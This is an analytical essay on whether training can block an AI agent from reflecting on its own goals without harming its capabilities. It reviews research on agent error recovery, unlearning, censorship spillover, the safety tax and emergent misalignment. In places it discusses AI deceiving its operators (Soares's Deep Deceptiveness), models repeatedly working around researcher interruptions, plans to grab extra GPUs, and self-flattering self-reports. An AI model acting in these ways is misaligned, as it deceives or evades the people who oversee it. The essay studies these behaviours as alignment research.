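The household agent had learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was no better at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Stepping back requires an agent to notice that its current attempt is going badly. In the text adventure it improved at this during the first few steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full episode.

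An agent can also recognise a problem and fail to act on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5.5 impossible tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of the tasks, but it also stopped and gave the correct reason, without inventing a result, in only 40.6%.

Self-assessment helps an agent plan only if the agent responds to it correctly. The researchers then searched for better prompts and control software for the model. When they rewarded both stopping on impossible tasks and completing feasible ones, the stopping score rose from 53% to 77% and the completion score from 56% to 72%, at least on the tasks used for the search. When they rewarded only stopping, the agent's success on new, feasible retail tasks fell from 59% to 28%.

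Self-assessment can be very useful when an agent's main decision is who should do the work. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) describes several agents that pass tasks to one another based on each agent's estimate of how well it will do. Replacing these estimates with a fixed confidence reduced accuracy by 6.8 points. But this measures the value of a component that the designers built in, and a model trained to deny its inner states might still estimate its chances well. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that self-assessment may be specific to the task, which would make it easier for a model to keep this ability while denying its inner states.

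### How much self-knowledge is there to lose?

Current models may know little about their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how they would behave on nine tests. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to their behaviour, with a correlation of 0.04 (1 would be perfect). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models had no apparent advantage in predicting themselves.

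Asking about the model itself, rather than AI agents in general, mainly made the answers more flattering. Estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives a more favourable account of earlier work, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. It attributes this advantage to a model's access to its own learned concepts, which does not require awareness of how it reaches its answers.

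If Blandfort and Pawar are right, a goal block would currently take little accurate self-knowledge away from a model. If the block applied only to first-person questions, the battery agent could also still ask what AI agents tend to want when they do long research projects, and learn about as much as it would by asking about itself. It would miss anything specific to its own drives, which could be a lot. On tests of whether agents follow a company's rules, about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Models can't yet predict much of this variation, but a model that learned to would lose more from a goal block.

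## What could keep a block narrow, and what would make it spread?

If current models know little about themselves, a goal block takes little from them directly, and most of the capability loss would have to come from the block spreading to other kinds of reflection. For example, an agent might stop questioning its methods as well as its goals. Some researchers think training can give a capable model almost any limit, however arbitrary, and leave its other abilities nearly intact. Others expect a limit on reflection to spread or fail once the model works on hard enough problems. Both sides argue mostly from thought experiments. Newer studies of how agents recover from mistakes test some of their assumptions, but none involves a goal block.

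### Quick to notice small mistakes, slow to notice large ones

The most concrete plan for a narrow block comes from the discussion of Lucassen's argument. Developers would train an agent to notice low-level mistakes quickly but leave it slow to notice high-level ones. They would build training tasks with an explicit stack, insert mistakes only at known lower levels, and reward the agent for noticing them. They would leave out mistakes near the top because they would consider quick recovery there a dangerous capability. This plan leaves a skill untrained instead of suppressing it, so it needs no filter and no detector that could misfire. But it works only if practice at the lower levels doesn't carry over to the upper ones, and according to the stepping-back argument, it will.

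An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on where the slow recovery begins. If an agent makes nᵢ mistakes at level i and takes tᵢ hours to notice each one, it loses Σ nᵢtᵢ hours in total. For the 1,000-hour battery project, suppose that:

| Level | Mistakes | Hours to notice each | Hours lost | Hours lost if the block leaks to level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 20 |
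| 2 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Total | | | 74 | 264 |

Without a block, the agent loses 74 hours. A block confined to level 5 adds no further loss, because none of these mistakes is at level 5. But if the block spreads to level 4, and the agent needs 200 hours instead of 10 to notice that the company wants a remedy rather than an explanation, it loses 264 hours, more than a quarter of the project.

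If level-4 mistakes happen only once in 100 projects, the leak raises the average loss per project by 1.9 hours, from 64.1 to 66, which a developer could easily overlook. It would add 50 hours per project only if the agent misread the company's aim in about one project in four. A slight leak at a lower level could do more harm than a severe one at level 4. If the agent took 10% longer to notice its mistakes at levels 1 to 3, it would lose another 6.4 hours per project.

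### How quickly today's agents recover

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured something close to these recovery times in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They collected 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on office-style tasks that took more than 60 steps on average. Annotators marked the decisive mistake in each run. About a fifth of these were slips in execution, such as a wrong click, which usually show up on the next screen. The others were higher-level mistakes, such as misreading information, planning badly or stopping too early. These stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step.

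The researchers restored each run to the point just after the mistake and let the same agent continue. Without help, the agents rescued 48 of the 619 runs, 33 with slips in execution and none with planning mistakes. When told that something had gone wrong, they rescued 15 more, almost all of them cases of misreading. When also told where the mistake was, they rescued another 23, of which 19 involved planning.

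Current agents already have roughly the uneven profile that the plan calls for, although nobody set out to give it to them. GPT 5.5 still completes 85% of these tasks when it starts from scratch, which supports the idea that an agent can be slow to notice high-level mistakes and still do good work. However, the high-level mistakes here were at levels 2 and 3 of the planning stack, where the agents misjudged how to do a task. The study did not test whether they could question what the task was for.

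Gillen objected that the plan would limit an agent to moderately hard problems, and Hu, Li and colleagues provide some support. They fine-tuned a small model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, which raised the share of its own failed runs that it could rescue from 0.35% to 10.33% and its success rate on new tasks from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on a similar amount of error-free work raised the success rate only to 13.8% and did not improve recovery. A developer who withholds recovery training at the upper levels would therefore give up some general ability, though nobody has measured how much of the gain came from each level.

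Even the trained model never recovered when 20 or more steps had passed since the mistake. This was probably a memory limit, because the agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. It is still an example of recovery improving for recent mistakes but not for old ones.

### Why an old mistake costs more than time

In practice, mistakes lead to more mistakes, although the invented example treats them as independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. An agent's next step was wrong 3% to 5% of the time after a correct step, and 40% to 58% of the time after a wrong one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) adds that an agent has fewer ways to recover as its work proceeds. A level-4 mistake that goes unnoticed for 200 hours could therefore set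 the agent back by far more than 200 hours, because it may also have to undo what it built on the mistake.

The first mistake was a reasoning or planning error in 46% of the runs that went wrong. Agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of the runs with a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the first one. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in about one run in seven.

How much this matters depends on the feedback agents get from their environment. The software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests alerted them to the problem. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had less feedback to help them find a fix. *ASIWorld* (2026) similarly reports that most agents in a simulated survival world eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled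 when no error message prompted them to act.

A leak should therefore do the least damage where someone or something other than the agent reports the mistake. The battery company could correct a level-4 mistake after reading an interim report, even if the agent would never have noticed it. Mistakes at levels 2 and 3 often go unreported, so a leak into those levels would be harder to compensate for.

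Another model could also do some of the checking. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to find the first mistake in a run. It outperformed much larger frontier models, the best of which found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. Using Scout to choose between an agent's attempts at each task raised the success rate on a set of computer-terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. A developer could use such a checker to limit the damage from a block that spreads. But choosing between attempts requires finishing several of them, which would be expensive for a 1,000-hour project.

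### Arbitrary limits that a capable model might learn

In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a written dialogue, Matt MacDermott and Jeremy Gillen discuss whether an AI that can complete a six-month research project must pursue its goal by every means it knows. MacDermott thinks it need not, because a system may not use everything it knows when it plans. A model might understand how to take control of extra GPUs, the chips that run AI models, without ever considering this as a way to finish its project. Similarly, the battery agent could know a great deal about conflicting motives and never apply that knowledge to itself.

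Language models do have strange gaps of this kind. MacDermott gives the example of a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The model has the fact but can retrieve it in only one direction.

He then describes three limits that developers could train into a model. In the first, the model outputs only "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah", and otherwise behaves as a capable agent. He is more than 80% confident that such a model would usually learn a simple rule for these prompts, separate from its ordinary planning. Gillen at first thought the model could just as well be an agent that sees great beauty in the word, or one with a compulsion to say it, but eventually agreed that a simple rule was plausible for a single token.

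In the second, training prevents the model from using the letter "g" in its chain of thought. MacDermott expects this to have a weak and fairly random effect on which strategies the model considers. For instance, the model might be less likely to use a research technique called "graph aggregation". Gillen agrees that something like this would probably happen when a problem has many solutions. If a problem has only one, he expects the model to find it anyway, since failing on such problems would have lowered its score in training.

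In the third, another model monitors the chain of thought and rewards research in the style of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. MacDermott expects the resulting model to be competent but to ignore some effective strategies that other models would pursue.

These cases make it plausible that a capable model can have limits that serve none of its own purposes. They also suggest that a limit is harder to contain when its boundary is harder to recognise. "Blah" is a single token in the prompt, and a program could check for it perfectly. The ban on "g" is just as easy to check, but it already affects the choice of research methods, which have nothing to do with spelling. Research style is a matter of judgment, so the model has to learn the boundary from another model's assessments.

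A goal block resembles the research style more than the other two. No particular word marks the move from level 4 to level 5. "What is this for?" could belong to either, depending on what "this" refers to, and that may depend on hours of earlier work. MacDermott predicts that in the research style case the model would miss some good ideas, so even on his account a block defined by meaning would probably spread a little. He and Gillen disagree more about whether it would last.

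### Whether a limit survives months of hard work

Gillen accepts that training can instil habits unrelated to an agent's goal, but he expects the agent's problem-solving to override many of them. For example, an agent trained to do research in Schmidhuber's style might compare its work with others' after six months and notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas. It would treat this as a weakness and try to correct it, perhaps by practising other ways of generating ideas. If the training had instead changed the agent's goal so that it wanted to work in this style, the behaviour would be much harder to override, and the agent might keep it even after discovering that it got in the way of another goal.

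If this is right, a goal block would last longer in an agent that wanted to leave its goals unexamined than in one that did so only out of habit. But an agent that reasoned its way to this wish would have to do some of the thinking the block is meant to prevent. If training instilled the wish instead, the block would depend on another drive that the agent hadn't examined.

Gillen also points out that training on behaviour does not determine where in the model a limit sits. The research style could come from a preference, a filter on thoughts, a bias in memory or hundreds of small biases throughout the network. These could all look the same in training but generalise differently. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions on either side, including Gillen's prediction that the agent would correct the habit.

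Gillen also argues more generally that research trains an agent to fill gaps in its knowledge. Researchers constantly find that they lack some knowledge, work out how to get it, and use it to continue planning. An agent that does original research must have learned this pattern from thousands of varied examples. Gillen thinks that at least ten parts of any novel six-month project would be less like the agent's training than the plan to get extra GPUs. If the agent can handle those parts, he sees no reason why it would fail to plan for the GPUs. MacDermott replies that this depends heavily on how the system learns, since the model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son shows how much access to knowledge can vary with context.

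The dialogue ends before Gillen and MacDermott discuss reflection properly, but Gillen guesses at what MacDermott would say. On that guess, a mind that doesn't reflect much is fairly simple, and developers could suppress reflection by training a model on examples of not reflecting, even where reflection would be obvious and useful. Gillen then describes the loss as a "small-ish capability penalty", but he is reconstructing an opponent's view and hasn't tried the method himself.

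Lucassen recognised the idea as close to his own. In a comment on *Context-dependent consequentialism*, he described a possible sweet spot, in which an agent plans well enough to be useful but doesn't notice and resolve conflicts in what developers have asked of it. His example was an accountant for the Nazis who thinks only about accounting. Gillen doubted that such a sweet spot exists and asked for a task that an AI could do significantly better than people without ever failing and reconsidering its high-level strategy. Accounting seems a poor candidate, because the accountant can do routine work for years without any failure that calls the whole job into question.

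Lucassen conceded that the example was weaker than he had thought, but he didn't think his proposal required such a task. The agent could fail and reconsider as often as necessary, as long as it never went above a certain level of the stack. He thought it should be fairly easy to train a model to be excessively persistent in some areas and work normally in others. He was much less sure how robust the boundary between them would have to be.

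Gillen agreed that such a limit is possible, but thought installing it would require a deep understanding of the model's internals. He thought ordinary training would be unreliable for this, because the limit would have to keep working after the model had spent six months on an impossible problem, even while the limit was obstructing the solution. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes about AI alignment, makes a related argument that high capability involves deep change in a mind, which puts strong forces on everything in it. A limit installed by training at the start of a project might not fit the agent that exists at the end.

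Gillen's objection is strongest if the block gets in the way of solving the problem. A block that spread to level 3 would do this in the battery project, because the agent has to abandon the old test records to succeed. A block confined to level 5 usually wouldn't, because the agent can solve the problem without deciding whether it ought to serve the company. The exception would be a problem on which every approach at levels 1 to 4 had failed. A developer who wants a lasting block therefore has a reason to give the agent problems it can solve, or at least to let it report failure. Neither helps much if the developer wants the agent to solve problems that nobody else can.

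### How harmless skills could lead to a blocked conclusion

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares considers a similar block on deception. He imagines developers who train an AI against deception until its internal mechanisms shut down any thought heading that way. He argues that this can fail even if the training does exactly what the developers intended.

In his view, deceptiveness is not a simple property of individual thoughts. If deceiving its operators would help an AI complete its task, that is a fact about its situation, and a general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts. The AI has learned many general skills, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. Each is harmless and useful, and none leads to deception in training. But the AI may one day combine them in a new way that benefits from deceiving its operators, without having any thought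 that the block would detect.

Soares thinks that training an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts barely affects its ordinary work, but that training it not to combine useful skills in new ways would be "crippling", because much of intelligence consists of doing that. A developer therefore has to choose between a narrow block, which does little harm to the AI's abilities but becomes less reliable as the AI improves, and a broad one, which damages general ability. So a block's success in a weaker model is little evidence that it will hold in a stronger one.

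This argument applies to a goal block only if the blocked conclusion would help the agent with its work. Deception helps the AI in Soares's story, so its problem-solving keeps leading it back to deception. Reflection on level 5 often has no such benefit. An agent trying to fix a bug can combine its skills in many ways without finding a use for the fact that two of its drives conflict. That changes if the conflict harms the work. If a drive toward tidy results kept producing analyses that failed on new data, the battery agent would have a practical reason to look for the cause, and ordinary debugging could lead it to the drive.

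Soares sees two solutions. One is to build an AI that could consider deceiving its operators as hard as it liked and correctly conclude that it shouldn't. For a goal block, the equivalent would be an agent whose drives don't conflict in any way that matters, but a developer who could build one would hardly need the block. The other solution is to ensure that the AI never combines its skills in the wrong way. He thinks this is possible in principle but requires far more understanding of the AI's mind than developers expect.

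Soares says that his story is fanciful and that real AI systems will think differently. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked him why the AI would reach the conclusion in such an elaborate way rather than a more mundane one, and Soares called the question fair. It is a criticism of the story more than of the argument, since a block that fails in a mundane way is even less reliable than one that fails only in an elaborate way. Xu also thought that people who want honest AI mostly plan to train it to report its thinking faithfully, not only to penalise deception.

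A block can make an agent less capable even if it holds. Lucassen acknowledged that his strategy would fail if the agent put more and more effort into getting past the block, until it either succeeded or became useless for anything else. Some models showed a mild version of this in experiments by Long and colleagues, repeatedly restarting a check that the researchers kept cutting off. An agent that didn't notice the interruption, or didn't care about it, would avoid this problem. Lucassen and colleagues name unstable preferences as a risk factor separate from stepping back, and a block would also have much less to prevent in an agent with stable preferences.

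### Can a strong reasoner have a gap about itself?

Herd compares a trained gap in an agent's thinking about itself to a dike that is bound to burst. A developer would be asking the agent to theorize brilliantly about every system except itself, even though its own nature is highly relevant to its work.

Herd also argues that the inhibition would end up just strong enough for the situations that occur in training. Ordinary training on tasks penalises a model for switching goals halfway through, because it then fails the task. As the model switches less often, training penalises it less often, so there is less to strengthen the inhibition further. If a situation in deployment creates more pressure to reconsider goals, the inhibition will probably fail. Developers could deliberately provoke such reasoning in training and penalise it, but he doubts that they would do this thoroughly enough to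 prevent it every time. A single failure might be enough if the agent can store its conclusion in lasting memory.

The evidence on current models mostly counts against the first argument. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own behaviour very poorly, even though models of the same generation are excellent at debugging code. Skill at analysing other systems evidently does not automatically produce self-knowledge, so it may be quite normal for a language model to have a gap in its knowledge of itself.

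But a model may lack an ability only because it hasn't been trained in it. Scout learned to find mistakes better than much larger models after training on fewer than 2,000 labelled runs. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train agents to find the causes of their own failures, and if they do, the agents' self-knowledge could improve quickly. A block would then have to keep working against an ability that developers were strengthening for other reasons.

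An agent could also recognise that it never examines its own goals, infer that someone trained it this way, and carry on with its work without examining them. The woman who chose not to find out how harmful the cigarette was likewise knew what she didn't know. Herd allows that developers might need the block to last only for a limited time.

### Testing for damage over time

In 2024, Lucassen proposed testing directly whether a long-lasting block damages an agent. Researchers would censor forbidden thoughts with the best available method while the agent worked on long tasks, and check whether its performance declined. They would repeat the test with each new generation of models. If it became harder to censor the most capable models for long periods without reducing their performance, that would be a warning sign.

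He expected damage because any method of blocking a thought has to make stepping back fail just when the thought would otherwise occur. The man in his thought experiment shovels badly or forgets to drink for the same reason. That moment might never come on a short task, but it might come many times on a long one.

Lucassen also wanted to measure how well developers can separate an ability in one area from the same ability in another, for instance by making a model bad at stepping back in one kind of task but not in others. He thought the tools available at the time were not particularly good at this. Measurements of how far other kinds of trained restrictions spread beyond their targets give some idea of what is possible now.

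A test that compared only average performance could miss the most important kind of leak. In the invented example, a leak to level 4 wastes 190 hours in a project with a level-4 mistake, but if only one project in 100 has such a mistake, the average loss is 1.9 hours per project. Researchers would learn more by planting mistakes at each level and comparing how long the agent takes to notice them with and without the block. If the agent noticed mistakes at levels 1 to 4 more slowly with the block, that would be direct evidence of leakage and would show how far down the stack the block had spread.

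## How narrow have trained blocks been in practice?

Nobody has yet tested a goal block by planting mistakes, but developers have trained language models to avoid many other subjects, and researchers have measured some of the side effects. These studies looked at blocks on politics, biological weapons and harmful requests, so they apply to goal blocks only by analogy. Some blocks had no measurable side effects, while at the other extreme a model lost about half of its accuracy on reasoning problems.

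### Political censorship and insecure code

Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many Chinese models refuse or deflect questions on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive. If this training affected only those subjects, a passing mention of one should make no difference to a programming task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests this on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

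CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, wrote 50 coding tasks and added a phrase to the model's instructions about who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions. Another language model graded the code for security, and it was 91% accurate on 85 responses a person also graded.

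Without any added phrase, 19% of the code was vulnerable to attack. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable, or 68 of 250 responses instead of about 48. CrowdStrike calls this rise of about eight percentage points an increase of almost 50%. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, chance alone would produce a gap this large in one or two of the 121 versions. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. This is stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike does not say how large those overall effects were.

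DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. Its chain of thought often contained a detailed plan for the program, sometimes with pieces of code, before the model gave a one-sentence refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on the 99 subjects the model censored most, the chain of thought nearly always contained far more relevant keywords than the answer. This part of the block therefore acts between the reasoning and the answer, and leaves much of the reasoning intact. The AI company Perplexity later retrained the model to remove the censorship. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the new version did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning, so the censorship probably wasn't reducing the model's performance much in those areas.

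The finding about insecure code may not hold up. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz reports that four tests found no noticeable effect. The first compared two of CrowdStrike's phrases with a control on 20 tasks, five times each. The others, gersonkroiz says, used a simpler yes-or-no grader, ordinary programming problems, and 282 samples from a security benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model. The model began to refuse some of the programming problems only when its instructions linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

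These tests are also inconclusive. With 100 responses per phrase, the first test would usually miss an increase of eight percentage points. The grader also judged 85% of the code vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, so the tasks or the grading must have differed a lot from CrowdStrike's. CrowdStrike's description leaves out many details needed for a replication.

If the effect is real, it has at least two plausible explanations. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected its behaviour in general. That would be a clear case of leakage. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* suggests that the training data may contain less good code from regions such as Tibet, in which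 case the extra flaws would have nothing to do with a block.

A larger comparison of models is harder to interpret. In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The firm's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 130% worse on security when the user appeared to work for the US government. Two other Chinese models got slightly worse, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and Claude improved. But working for the US government is not a censored subject, so this result mostly concerns how models treat different users. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. The firm has no proof that the flaws are intentional, and it sells AI evaluation services.

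Kimi K2.5 refused 32% of the politically sensitive coding tasks but had the best security score of the five models, better than Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. A model can evidently refuse many politically sensitive tasks and still write secure code.

### Spread to neighbouring subjects

Censorship spreads much more to subjects that resemble the censored one. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes a test of whether rules about China also affect answers about other countries. Four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on topics ranging from cuisine to human rights. Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 2 meant material about China had displaced much of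 the answer and 3 meant the answer barely addressed the country.

All four models gave clear answers to questions about cuisine, geography, history and most economic subjects. On political opposition, 69% of Kimi's answers and 19% of DeepSeek's scored 2 or 3. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi gave one sentence about Australia and then described China's commitment to peaceful development. Whether a country was friendly or hostile to China made no difference. The models had apparently learned to react to a kind of political question rather than to questions about China.

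Taiwan was an exception because the country itself set off the response. Even a question about its national cuisine could produce a statement that Taiwan belongs to China. On the ten most sensitive subjects, the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin, so the same block can be fairly narrow in one setting and broad in another.

The experiment used one trial per question in each language and accessed the models through a service that may add its own instructions, so some of the behaviour may come from those instructions rather than from training. Still, the spread appeared in Kimi's answers about foreign politics and not in its code, which was secure. A test on distant subjects such as coding would have missed nearly all of it.

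China's rules for approving models have this weakness. A developer must show that its model responds acceptably to at least 90% of 2,000 test questions and wrongly refuses no more than 5% of the harmless ones. But developers probably write the harmless questions themselves, as CEIAS points out, so a model can pass while refusing many harmless questions close to the boundary. A developer testing a goal block could make the same mistake by checking only whether the battery agent still writes good code, and not whether it still asks what the company needs.

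### Removing knowledge

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with text related to biological weapons and some without. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training, including many harmless ones.

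The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning, which means suppressing knowledge that a model already has. After the model is trained, developers add small components to it and train them to make activations on text about the dangerous subject point at right angles to the original ones, while keeping activations on harmless text the same.

Both methods greatly reduced the models' scores on questions about the dangerous material. Filtering lowered scores to the level of guessing on the harder version of the test, in which the models did not see the possible answers side by side. Both methods had only small effects on general ability, which was measured with tests of everyday physical reasoning, text comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. Filtering caused no apparent net loss outside biology.

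In a second test, the models received 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still reason about facts they lacked. The models with circuit breaking often failed because the method had impaired their ability to think about the subject. A goal block's effect is closer to this impairment than to a lack of facts.

Circuit breaking interfered with thought about one subject and did little damage to others, which is encouraging for a developer who wants a narrow block. But the dangerous material has a distinctive vocabulary, and a model needs that material for almost nothing else. Other unlearning methods have done worse. O'Brien and colleagues left one out of the comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Their models were also small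 and had no training as assistants, and the tests used short questions, which couldn't detect damage to long-horizon planning.

Filtering would be a poor way to create a goal block. Even if a developer removed every text about AI systems' motives from the training data, the battery agent could still read a paper about conflicting drives during its research and apply its ideas to itself, just as the filtered models could use a passage about biology. The skill of asking why one is doing something also appears throughout human writing, so no filter could remove it and leave a usable training set.

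The researchers draw a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. They note that when other teams filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour, even after safety training. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for behaviour that requires no precise knowledge. Value-reflection requires some self-knowledge, but it is mostly a way of thinking.

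The researchers also added deliberately false biology to the training data. Training the filtered models on it often raised their scores on the dangerous material, possibly because it familiarised them with the subject. Training a model on false statements about its goals would carry a similar risk, since those statements would also draw the model's attention to its goals.

### The reasoning cost of safety training

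The largest side effects come from training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters that had already gone through training in reasoning. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, in one of two styles. In the first, the model thought for a moment, always in the same words, and refused. In the second, it reasoned at length before it responded. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science problems, and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer:

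| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in reasoning | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After training in reasoning | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After long safety reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. Training on long safety reasoning lowered accuracy by seven points. None of the mathematics problems was harmful, so a narrow block would not have changed these scores.

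Training on the short refusals most likely taught the model both to refuse harmful requests and to stop thinking early, and the second habit spread to everything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* similarly found that training on short, confident reports of injected concepts made a model's answers to other questions shorter and less informative. But Huang and colleagues tested only these two sets of safety data, which differ in more than length. A third set, with short answers to harmless questions, would have shown how much of the loss came from brevity alone.

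A smaller loss can also mean a weaker block. In a second model, DeepSeek32B, training on long safety reasoning reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions only from 55.6% to 54.5%, but harmful answers also fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell so little because a closely related model had written the training examples, so their style was already familiar. A third model lost eight points on the same questions with no decrease in harmful answers, so safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability without producing a working block.

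Later studies treat this loss as a problem that better training can reduce. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it precisely. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, the safety tax is

max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)).

The tax is therefore 30.9 points for s1.1 with short refusals and 7.1 with long safety reasoning. The tax of a goal block could be defined the same way, using scores on long-horizon tasks instead of exam scores. To avoid the tax, *SAVeR²* fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards that a program can check.

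*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other remedies. One team took its safety examples from an existing reasoning model and kept only the best. Another froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, so that safety training couldn't change them. The paper also cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability, so short examples can't fully explain the damage.

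These remedies help, but they may not remove the loss completely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier work that a slight loss of general ability remains even with the better methods. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is also easier than training it to avoid reflecting on its values, because the trigger for a refusal is usually in the user's message, while a goal block has to respond to a thought the model itself produces during other work.

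### Why a narrow lesson becomes a general one

A model can learn something more general than its training examples require. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Two other possible examples are the insecure code that may follow a mention of Tibet and the poor mathematics that follows training on refusals.

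Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied why this happens in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Suppose the training examples consist of bad medical advice. A model can fit them by learning to give bad advice about medicine, or by becoming harmful in general. Both solutions explain the examples equally well, but ordinary fine-tuning tends to find the general one. To get the narrow one, the researchers added a penalty, so that training minimised

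L + λD,

where L is the error on the medical examples, D measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With the penalty, the model did learn the narrow behaviour, so a language model can represent a narrow solution. But the general solution achieved a lower error on the examples for the same amount of change to the model, and it held up better when the researchers disturbed it. This helps explain why training tends to produce the general solution unless the training process penalises it.

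The pattern does not always hold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found it more brittle than earlier studies had suggested. At first, a few good examples seemed to reverse the damage almost immediately. Much of that recovery depended on the length of the training responses, and after the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. As with safety training, an unintended feature of the examples strongly affected the result.

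For a goal block, the narrow solution is "don't ask what this is for at level 5", and the general one is "don't ask what this is for". The general solution is simpler and fits training examples about level 5 just as well, so ordinary fine-tuning may well produce it. A developer could add a penalty like the one above, with D measured on tasks where the agent has to question its aims at levels 1 to 4. Measuring D on cookery or history would give little protection, because the block would probably spread most to tasks close to the blocked ones, as it did with the political questions.

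### Which case a goal block most resembles

Two properties seem to explain much of the variation in these side effects. One is where the block acts, and the other is how much the blocked material has in common with useful work:

| Block | Where it acts | Overlap with useful skills | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship of Chinese politics | Largely between reasoning and answer | Little with coding, a lot with questions about other countries | Disputed for code, large for foreign politics |
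| Filtered training data | Knowledge | Little outside biology | None apparent outside biology |
| Circuit breaking | Internal activations | Little outside biology | Small, but the model can't use relevant passages |
| Short refusals | Reasoning | Large, if the model learns to think less | 31 points of accuracy in one model |
| Long safety reasoning | Reasoning | Smaller | 1 to 8 points |
| Fine-tuning on one bad behaviour | General dispositions | Large | Broad, unless a penalty confines it |

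If a goal block only had to exclude a subject, the best comparison would be circuit breaking. The block could detect talk of the agent's values and disrupt it. The agent might lose almost no capability, because its values have little to do with a subject like batteries and it would rarely need to think about them to do its work.

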